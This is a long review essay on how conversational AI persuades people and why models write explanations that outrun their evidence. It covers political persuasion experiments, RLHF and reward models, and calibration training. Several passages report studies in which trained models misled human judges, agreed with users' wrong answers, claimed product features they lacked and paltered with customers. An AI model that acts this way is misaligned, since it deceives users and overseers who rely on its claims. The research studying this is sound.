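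*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

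The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. An information prompt told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, and a storytelling prompt told it to share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative. The model moved people by 10.6 points with the information prompt and 8.3 with the basic one. None of the other prompts beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points, so the storytelling prompt moved people at least 0.9 points less than the information prompt.

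The storytelling prompt asked for a story rather than an explanation, so this result is weaker evidence against fit than it looks. A model arguing for more hospital funding might describe a patient who waited a year for an operation, which makes the issue vivid but doesn't connect facts the listener already had. A model given the information prompt, meanwhile, could link its facts in any way. Participants also rated political opinions, not how probable a factual claim was.

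Hackenburg and colleagues then measured the claim density of each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be very weak, almost perfect, or anywhere in between. The prompts also changed more than the number of claims, so adding one claim to an otherwise identical conversation might have a different effect.

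Another of their methods raised persuasion by much more than the extra claims would explain. They trained a model to estimate how far each reply would shift a person's opinion, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. With two open Llama models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the gain probably came from something else, such as better-chosen facts or clearer connections between them.

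Methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate too.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

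The information prompt similarly reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

The false claims seem to have been a side effect of the extra persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people more. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, and a model that makes so many may run out of true ones. This fits the earlier finding that mostly accurate claims can still raise belief in conspiracy theories.

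### Persuading people without evidence

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with a language model could substantially weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The model responded to each person's own theory. A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out why the conversations work.

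The conversations still reduced belief when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. They also worked when the model was brief, and when it supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade. They had no effect only when the model had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. People who said they had changed their minds mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-focused approach.

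This is good evidence that facts are necessary in such conversations. It is weaker evidence that links don't matter, because a model with no facts to present also has few facts to link, and a model that only supplied facts could still point out how they related to the theory.

The success of the brief version counts against a simple form of the claim-density account. A few facts that address a person's own reasons may persuade as much as many facts would. Debunking may also differ from building a belief. One well-chosen fact can refute a step that a conspiracy theory depends on, but an explanation of why the town's water is making people ill has to supply every step.

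### Expert persuaders and a slowed-down model

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points for the models.

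The models' messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the next experiment, the researchers limited some of the models to the debaters' length and speed. This cut those models' claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and their persuasive effect by 4.2 points. With these limits, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

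Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, AI and human persuaders no longer differed clearly. The number of claims could therefore account for much of AI's advantage.

The experiment that slowed the models down also shows that the number of claims alone doesn't determine persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of roughly 4.6. The slowed models made about 12, but the coached debaters were equally persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have persuaded people in some other way.

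Shorter messages also leave less room to connect facts. The unrestricted models wrote around 1,900 words per conversation, or about 52 per claim, while the slowed models wrote around 350, or about 29 per claim. The limit removed more than half of the claims and nearly half of the text around each remaining one. Any explanation of how the facts fitted together would have been in that text. The researchers found that the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, but a word count doesn't distinguish text that connects facts from padding.

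The limit lowered people's ratings of the models' arguments and of how much they learned from the conversations by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in ratings of feeling understood. These ratings don't settle the question either, since people could judge an argument stronger because it had more facts or because the facts fitted together better.

Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why making more claims is more persuasive, but they suggest three possibilities. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first is closest to the apparent-facts account. The third has more to do with trust in the case as a whole, and people might hardly need to remember the facts.

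### When asking for facts does not help

Asking a model for facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared an information prompt with a plain request to persuade in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about raising the US minimum wage and about college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. The information prompt gave no overall advantage in either experiment.

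The results differed between models. The table shows how much the conversations in the second experiment increased the share of people who took the model's side.

| Model | Plain prompt (points) | Information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the fall for GPT-5 repeats a pattern from the first experiment, in which the information prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

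Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The information prompt led the models to use more sources, evidence and numbers, but conversations with more of these did not change opinions more. The strategy most closely associated with persuasion was suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative. The suggestion itself might not have persuaded people, since a model may suggest an action mainly when the person already seems to agree.

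These ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not the number of claims, so they don't directly contradict the figure of 0.3 points per claim. They do suggest that extra evidence adds little in some conversations, perhaps because the plain prompt already produces a lot of it, or because the facts displace something more effective.

Chen and colleagues also question a different kind of evidence that facts matter. In experiments on three elections, Hause Lin and colleagues tested models that were not allowed to use facts. Such a ban could make a model worse at conversation in general. The same objection applies to the debunking dialogues without counterevidence, where the model may have failed to persuade people because it had to argue unnaturally.

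### What an explanation adds to a bare label

The political experiments compare one kind of argument with another, whereas *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations with simple verdicts. Its main analysis covers 589 people and 11,780 ratings of news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After people first rated a headline, an AI system labeled it true or false. For some people, it also gave a reason written by GPT-3. People could then change their rating.

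The system was sometimes deceptive, calling a false headline true or a true one false. The table gives the average ratings afterwards, calculated from the published regression.

| Headline | What the AI called it | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | True | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | True | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | False | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Compared with a deceptive verdict alone, a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by about a quarter of a point and lowered belief in true headlines by the same amount. The larger figures that Danry and colleagues report, 0.32 and −0.72, are interaction terms. They measure how the effect of explanations differed between conditions, so they have to be added to other terms to give the change in people's ratings.

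The verdict alone had a larger effect. Calling a false headline true instead of false raised its rating by 0.71 points, and calling a true headline false instead of true lowered its rating by 1.01. People evidently gave the system's opinion considerable weight even without any facts or connections between claims to support it.

But trust in AI doesn't easily account for the added effect of explanations. People who trusted AI more were swayed more by deceptive verdicts, yet adding explanations did not increase the effect significantly more for them than for other people. The researchers measured trust after the task, so people's experience with the system could have affected how much trust they reported.

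The extra effect also depended on the subject. When another 610 people judged trivia statements instead of headlines, a deceptive explanation had no reliable effect beyond that of the verdict. The verdict had a stronger effect for trivia than for headlines, so people may have felt less need for a reason.

#### Reasons that do not support the verdict

Danry and colleagues classified each explanation as logically valid, meaning the verdict must be true if the explanation is, or invalid, meaning the explanation only appears to support the verdict. For example, it is true that vaccine factories use freeze-drying, but that would not establish that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change.

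When the system called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid. The reported difference was 0.35 points, or about 0.23 once the other terms in the model are included. The exact size is uncertain because the published table for this analysis lists all 11,780 ratings, although according to the text it covered only people who saw explanations. Validity made no significant difference when the system called a true headline false, or for trivia.

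For false headlines, people seem to have paid some attention to whether the reasons supported the conclusion. If apparent facts persuaded merely by being there, an invalid explanation should have worked as well as a valid one. The apparent-facts account can still explain the result if people count only the facts that seem relevant, since a fact about freeze-drying has little bearing on whether vaccines are the main cause of climate change.

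The valid and invalid explanations also differed in their facts, because the researchers chose them from text that GPT-3 had generated instead of writing both versions from the same facts. An invalid explanation might have been less convincing because its facts were duller or harder to believe. Validity is also a stricter standard than coherence. The water-plant story is coherent, but even if the manager resigned because he knew about the solvent, that would not prove that the solvent caused the headaches.

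### Why the accounts are hard to separate

Each account predicts that more claims will usually increase belief. If a reader treats each claim as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, 37 claims have a combined ratio of 34, compared with 3.1 for 12 claims. A reader who judges by how much they trust the source could also become more confident, since a source that can list 37 facts seems to know the subject.

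Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence predicts the same thing. In his program ECHO, the solvent claim settled at 0.36 when it explained one fact and at 0.63 when it explained three, and it would settle at 0.87 if it explained 12. So if fit persuades people, we should expect a strong correlation between the number of claims and persuasion, provided that people see how the claims connect with the conclusion.

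Adding facts also adds pairs that a writer could connect, from 66 pairs among 12 facts to 666 among 37. A model would never connect them all, but a long answer will normally contain more connections than a short one. An experiment that changes only the prompt or the length therefore changes both the number of facts and the number of connections.

Counting claims can also obscure links, because some links are worded as facts. Software that extracts checkable claims could well include "The council was hiding the results," for example. The three facts about the town would then count as three claims and the full story as five. If the story persuaded more people, a researcher who looked only at the totals would attribute the difference to claim density, even though both additional claims were links.

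An apparent fact may need a link to another claim to seem relevant. A manager's resignation hardly seems to bear on a company's solvency until someone suggests that the two are connected. Once a reader accepts the suggestion, the resignation looks like another piece of evidence. Dividing the effect between the fact and the link would then be misleading, because neither would have persuaded the reader alone.

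Removing coherence can change the facts as well, as when the contradictions in the imaginary system Theta's explanations gave away the right answers.

### An experiment with fixed facts

None of these experiments with language models kept the facts the same and changed only the links between them. Pennington and Hastie's mock trials come closer, since only the order of the testimony changed, but the jurors had to work out the links themselves.

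A direct test could give participants the three facts about the town and ask how likely it is that solvent is making people ill. Participants would then read one of four randomly assigned texts and answer again. The texts would be the same length and come from the same model, each with a note that the model doesn't know whether the claim is true. The table shows what each account predicts for credence in the solvent claim.

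| Second text | If fit persuades | If apparent facts persuade |
|---|---|---|
| The three facts in scrambled order, with neutral padding | No change | No change |
| The facts with the solvent links, labelled as guesses | Rise | No change |
| The facts with the solvent links, worded as findings | Rise | Rise |
| The facts with links for a pollen story, labelled as guesses | Fall | No change |

The scrambled list controls for rereading the facts and for having a second chance to think. Comparing it with the labelled solvent links would show how much fit adds to belief when the links are not presented as findings. Comparing the two versions of the solvent story would show how much more people believe when they can mistake a guess for a finding.

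The pollen story, in which the manager leaves for a better job, is useful because a rise in the second group alone would not prove that people had made a mistake. Someone who had never connected the resignation with the water could reasonably become a little more worried after reading the suggestion. But the two groups that read labelled guesses would have the same facts, and both explanations are easy to invent. If one group ended at 30% and the other at 4%, the gap would be hard to justify, because the order in which people happen to hear of two possibilities is not evidence for either. Researchers could check this by later showing each group the other story, after which the two averages should converge.

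Participants might make their own links while reading the list, as the jurors did, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect of fit. Asking them at the end how they thought the facts were connected would show how often this happened. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with many claims, since pollen might simply be a more convincing cause of headaches than solvent.

If changes in credence had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 700 people per text would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two texts. The four texts would require about 2,800 people, less than a twentieth of the number in the 2025 political experiments.

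If statements labelled as guesses raised belief as much as apparent findings did, the labels would do little to protect readers. Readers would need to see a rival explanation or have the links between claims removed. If the labelled guesses had no effect on belief, a clear label might be enough.

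## Why do language models write explanations that outrun their evidence?

Little in a language model's training encourages it to label its guesses as guesses. Developers usually train a model first on existing text and then on people's ratings of its answers. Both stages can reward an explanation for fitting the answer, whether or not any evidence supports the explanation.

### Predicting the next word

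In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text one word (or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next word a probability, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. The probability of a whole explanation is a product:

P(explanation) = P(first word, after the question and answer) × P(second word, after all that) × …

This formula has no term for whether the explanation is true. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) compares the process to a random walk through a network of words, in which true and false continuations come from the same distribution.

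Pretraining still indirectly rewards accuracy on subjects that people have often written about accurately, because accurate chemistry, for example, makes a chemistry textbook easier to predict. Few people have written about one town's water plant, but novels and news reports describe many officials who resign because they know something. After "the manager resigned because", "he knew" is a likely continuation, and "nobody has reported why" is probably rare.

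Once a model has answered that there is solvent in the water, it is most likely to continue with sentences that support that answer. A question that assumes a claim, such as "Why is the water making people ill?", can have the same effect.

### Learning from people's preferences

The second stage often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

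Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. In the most widely used version, the rewards r(A) and r(B) of two answers determine how often raters prefer A:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training then looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to

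old probability × e^(β × reward)

Suppose that half of a model's answers give the solvent story and the other half state that the three facts don't settle the question. If raters prefer the story 70% of the time, its reward is higher by 0.85. When β is 1, the story's share of the answers rises from 50% to 70%. When β is 3, it rises to 93%, so a moderate preference among raters leads the model to give the story almost every time.

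None of these formulas includes the evidence about the water, so that evidence can change the reward only by changing which answer the rater prefers. A rater who looked up how often managers resign might prefer the cautious answer, but one without the time or means to check can only judge the answer by how it reads.

Earlier studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) suggest that such raters may approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or in agreement with them. In another study the paper cites, a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer website wrote longer answers of lower quality. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty or give little information, though it relies on published accounts of training rather than new measurements.

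Shapira and colleagues measured one such bias. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, agreement with the user rose on these questions as the number of replies grew. On the other questions, where corrections scored higher, the same procedure made agreement less common.

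Preference training therefore amplifies whatever raters reward, including accuracy. It has the most effect when the original model's answers were divided. If only 1% of the model's answers had contained the solvent story, the same 70% preference would raise that share to only 2.3% when β is 1. Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with the user and did not test whether reward models score linking claims higher, but the mathematics is the same for any feature of an answer.

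### Convincing the rater without being right

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, a model chose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short computer programs. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

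For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs usually tried only two or three simple ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
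|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The judges had not become careless, since those who checked programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training than before.

Before the training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made it easy to reject. After the training, such arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In the experiment with the imaginary system Theta, a contradiction was a useful warning because only wrong answers had contradictory explanations. Training that removes contradictions without correcting the answers also removes this warning.

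#### The missing passages

The reading results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored each argument without the passage, given only the question and the two options. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. With so little information about the correct answer, training could improve little except how persuasive the writing was.

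Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the reward increasing at the expense of accuracy. They attribute the original pattern to the missing text, but their comparison suggests that it was not the only cause. When they withheld the text from the newer model, it learned little, yet its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short too.

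Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version of it on the website LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that training software commonly shortens texts, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The critics answer that judges in the earlier experiments Wen and colleagues cite had other ways to check an argument.

The dispute makes the 2024 result narrower but more useful for this topic. The result now suggests that training makes models misleading when whoever gives the reward cannot compare an argument with the evidence. It no longer shows that ordinary preference training has this effect. A rater who reads about the manager's motive is likewise unable to check the argument against the evidence. The correction supports this interpretation, because the same kind of training made the model more accurate once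 the evidence was available.

#### A shop assistant that says yes

Liang, Hu and colleagues later found a similar effect in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), using a model acting as an assistant in a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a high screen resolution. The model's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't settle the question. The table shows how often a small Llama model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

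| The model's information | Claimed the feature before | Claimed the feature after |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim that a product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely. A customer who thought there was a 50% chance that the product had the feature should have raised that to 88% after hearing the claim from the original model, but only to 59% after hearing it from the trained one. Yet more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating.

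The model still seemed to have the information after training. The researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate what it treated as true. Training had weakened the connection between these probabilities and the model's claims to customers much more than it had reduced the accuracy of the probabilities.

Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also became more common, and customers who encountered it made worse purchases. Paltering increased by about 58% in the shop but only about 8% in a broader set of consulting tasks. The models were small and the reward depended on how satisfied customers were before they had used the product, so the effect in the shop is probably larger than it would be when developers train a general assistant. A language model also classified the statements, and people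 given the same task often disagreed with one another.

### Explaining a wrong answer on request

A model can defend a wrong answer when asked to, even without a special reward for doing so. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, chose the second-best answers to 500 everyday questions and told models to convince an audience that these were right. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. The official answer was "control", but ChatGPT defended "trouble" by saying that governments face many conflicts and challenges.

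People rated how convincing each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT's. The first ratings should have been about the same for all three models, because people were rating the same answers. But they differed by up to 0.78, more than any model's explanations raised the average, so the comparison between models means little.

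The researchers used another model to look for ten persuasive techniques. The table shows how often that model found the six most common ones in GPT-4's explanations, both for the everyday questions and for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Technique | Everyday questions | Does one sentence follow from another? |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the answer as better than the others | 90% | 37% |
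| Choosing favourable evidence | 79% | 55% |
| Choosing favourable facts | 67% | 49% |
| Building a detailed scenario | 63% | 24% |
| Reframing the question | 48% | 93% |
| Overstating confidence | 38% | 78% |

If two boys in shorts and sandals are throwing pebbles into water, then two boys are throwing pebbles into water. In one example of reframing, GPT-4 rejected this inference because the second statement left out the clothes. Its explanation replaced the question of whether the statement follows with the question of whether it is a complete summary.

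Some of these techniques came from the instructions, which told the models to call the wrong answer "definitely correct" and, for the everyday questions, to say why each other option was wrong. The study shows that models can use these techniques on request, but not how often they do so unprompted. Ajwani and colleagues expect the techniques to appear in explanations of right answers too, but didn't count them there. If they do appear there, readers can't use them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

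A resident who asks a model to explain why the water is harmful has made a similar request without meaning to.

### Plausible, faithful or supported

An explanation can be plausible, faithful or supported by evidence without being either of the other two. Critics often call explanations that go beyond their evidence unfaithful, but lacking evidence and being unfaithful are different faults.

| What the model writes next | Plausible? | Faithful? | Supports the claim? |
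|---|---|---|---|
| "A laboratory found solvent in the tap water", which is true but had no effect on the answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Your question suggested that you expected a yes", which is what produced the answer | No | Yes | No |
| "The manager resigned because he knew", a guess added afterwards | Yes | No | No |

Raters can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, and whether it is supported by checking the evidence. They can hardly judge whether it is faithful, because they can't see what produced the answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that demand for user-friendly products has pushed developers towards plausible explanations, which has perhaps made explanations less faithful. The same pressure could make them less well supported, since a plausible guess takes less effort than an observation.

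Researchers can test faithfulness by finding out whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Other models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

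gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were more capable, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain information that other models lack.

Around 5–15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so this plausible principle had not determined its choice.

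This test would not detect an unsupported claim. If a model diagnosed heart disease in everyone over 50 and always gave age as its reason, its diagnoses would be perfectly predictable but often wrong.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people evaluate a model's explanations as arguments rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. A doctor could ask the model for the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide. This is good advice for claims about the world, but it fits poorly with their view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The doctor could safely act on a genuine laboratory report regardless of why the model cited it.

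### Does the fault lie in the architecture?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the problem comes from how language models work, not just from how they are trained. They coin the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating claims. In their view, a model has no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim, so greater size, search and other tools can only make it "more convincing rather than more knowing". They base this argument on a stage-by-stage comparison of human judgement with a model's workings, not on a new experiment.

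The experiments on training count against the strongest version of this view. Liang and colleagues' model kept much of its information about the products while its claims drifted away from that information, even though the architecture had not changed. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct outputs. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. If the architecture made plausibility replace accuracy, changing the reward should not have made so much difference.

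The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured were an imperfect signal of the models' uncertainty, though much of that signal did not reach the reader. Those probabilities contradict another claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, that models have no internal signal of uncertainty.

Mathematics provides a harder test, because language models now write proofs in a form that a program called a proof checker can verify step by step. Some of these proofs solve problems that had been open for decades. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, however natural it sounds. When a reward comes from a proof checker or from tests of a program, it doesn't depend on what a rater finds convincing. Shapira and colleagues note that any bias towards wrong outputs is then a mistake in how someone specified the check.

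Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that the checker does the evaluating and the model only produces candidates. They accept that outside constraints can tie a model's text to the facts. But scientists also depend on instruments and colleagues to catch their mistakes. Someone deciding whether to believe a proof needs to know whether the whole process is reliable, not which part of it found the errors.

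The definition of Epistemia also makes the claim hard to test. Under this definition, Epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate, because the reader has received a conclusion without judging it. No improvement in accuracy could refute the claim, but the claim then describes what readers do more than what models can do. A reader who accepts a correct answer without checking it may still be reasonable if the source has a good record.

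Their view is more convincing in a weaker form, which is that next-word prediction doesn't guarantee that a model will evaluate a claim before asserting it. Search helps when the relevant evidence exists. A model that searched for news of the water plant might find the manager's letter, or figures on how often managers resign, and either should change its answer. But search doesn't ensure that a cited page supports the claim, and people trusted answers more even when Ding and colleagues attached links at random. A proof checker verifies the proof but not the prose around it, so a model could still add a false explanation of why the theorem matters.

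Most explanations can't be checked the way a proof can. If the manager never told anyone why he left, no search or test can establish his motive. To discourage unsupported explanations, a rater comparing "he resigned because he knew" with "nobody has reported why he resigned" would have to reward the second answer for admitting that the reason is unknown.

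## How could training reward evidential support?

Raters may never prefer an admission of ignorance to a good story, but developers can change what they ask raters to score. They could reward a model for making claims that sources support, leaving readers with accurate beliefs, giving arguments that wouldn't work equally well for the opposite claim, or stating confidence that matches its accuracy. Researchers have tried versions of all four, though not always with human readers, and a model can learn to game each one.

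### Claims that sources support

A support reward is higher when an answer's cited sources back up its claims. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, an early system built around such support. GopherCite wrote each answer together with a quotation from a document, and software restricted the quotation to the document's exact words so that GopherCite couldn't invent one. A person checking an answer could then read one passage instead of a whole web page. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) reports that models trained to quote more from their training data, such as Wikipedia, also became more truthful.

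Other methods score each sentence for accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Zhang and colleagues, in which a model attaches a confidence score to every sentence. The reward depends on that score and on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct.

Checking sentences one by one can miss an unsupported link between them, just as fact-checkers can miss paltering. If a model lists the three facts about the town in order, a checker will find three supported claims and give a perfect score, even though many readers will infer the link.

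A checker that splits a sentence into separate claims may also miss the link between them. "The manager resigned because headache visits had risen" contains two true claims, that he resigned and that visits had risen. If the checker verifies only those two, it doesn't test whether he resigned because of the rise.

Even when a checker catches the guessed links, a model can raise its score by adding true facts, because the score is an average that counts every claim equally. An account with three supported facts and two guessed links is 60% supported. Adding five true facts about the plant's history raises that to 80%, although the story still depends on both guesses.

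A stricter reward could leave out the linking claims and score only what the remaining facts support, as the monitor for misleading social media feeds does. Its designers tested the monitor as an alarm but not as a training reward, so its usefulness in training is only inferred.

A reward based on people's preferences would also encourage a model to add links whether or not they were relevant, because people trusted answers more even when the links came from unrelated questions. A reward for support avoids this only if the judge compares the source with the claim. Models often do this judging, and *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that superficial cues can steer them. Even a careful judge could not tell from the citations that a model had picked three suspicious facts out of 200.

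### The reader's beliefs after reading

Developers could avoid these problems by scoring how accurate a reader's beliefs are after reading. A misleading link would then lower the reward however the model worded it, and so would a misleading selection of facts.

One way to score a belief is by its squared error. If a reader gives a claim a credence of q, the error is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. If the evidence warrants a credence of p, the expected error is:

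p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

No text based on the same evidence can reduce the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when the reader's credence equals what the evidence warrants. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper."

| Resident's credence after reading | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 8.7%, as the evidence warrants | 0.079 |
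| 5%, unchanged | 0.081 |
| 40%, after a persuasive solvent story | 0.177 |

Moving the resident's belief to 40% instead of 8.7% raises the expected squared error by 0.313², or about 0.098, but it might also raise the preference rating. In the earlier example, raters preferred the solvent story to a cautious answer 70% of the time, so the story's reward was 0.85 higher. A developer who subtracted the squared error from that reward would have to multiply the error by about nine for the cautious answer to score higher.

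Answers also have to be scored over many questions, because the cautious answer does better only on average. If the town's water does turn out to contain solvent, the resident at 40% has an error of 0.36, compared with 0.83 for the resident at 8.7%, so the misleading story would get a higher reward in that one case.

#### Linguistic calibration

Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model on a reward of this kind. The method works as follows:

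1. Take a quiz question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Have the model write the paragraph.
3. Give the paragraph and the question to a reader, who assigns probabilities to the possible answers.
4. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

The logarithm is also a proper scoring rule. Small language models acted as the reader during training, because asking people to read every paragraph would have been too expensive. Before this training, Band and colleagues taught the model to express confidence. They had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised these, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. They then trained the original model on the summaries.

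They tested the result on human readers. The table compares it with a model rewarded for correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right.

| Training | Readers' correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct answer | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Summaries with stated confidence, no reward | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Summaries, then reward for the reader's forecast | 60.1% | 0.116 |

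Readers of the first model's paragraphs were right about 60% of the time but must have been almost certain of their answers, since the gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 40 points. Most of the improvement came from teaching the model to state its confidence, before it received any reward for the reader's forecast.

One prompt requested a paragraph about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, which was the silencer. The model trained for correctness generated the claim that he invented the Maxim machine gun, which was his father's invention, and added that it had helped win the First World War and earned him a nickname. The calibrated model assigned 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. Its top answer was also wrong, but the percentages gave readers some reason to consider the silencer.

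Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and many of the paragraphs stated percentages outright, so the task was close to copying a number from a page. The results don't show whether a vivid story would move readers' estimates away from the stated percentage, as the experiments on added motives suggest it might. Calibration was also worse on unfamiliar subjects. On biomedical questions, simulated readers had a calibration error of 0.342, still well below the 0.620 for the model trained on correctness.

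When the models wrote short biographies, 44.5% of their claims were correct after training on the summaries with stated confidence, compared with 39.9% after training with the correctness reward. Band and colleagues attribute the difference to less precise claims. A model that earns a factuality reward for every true claim could therefore improve its score by being vague.

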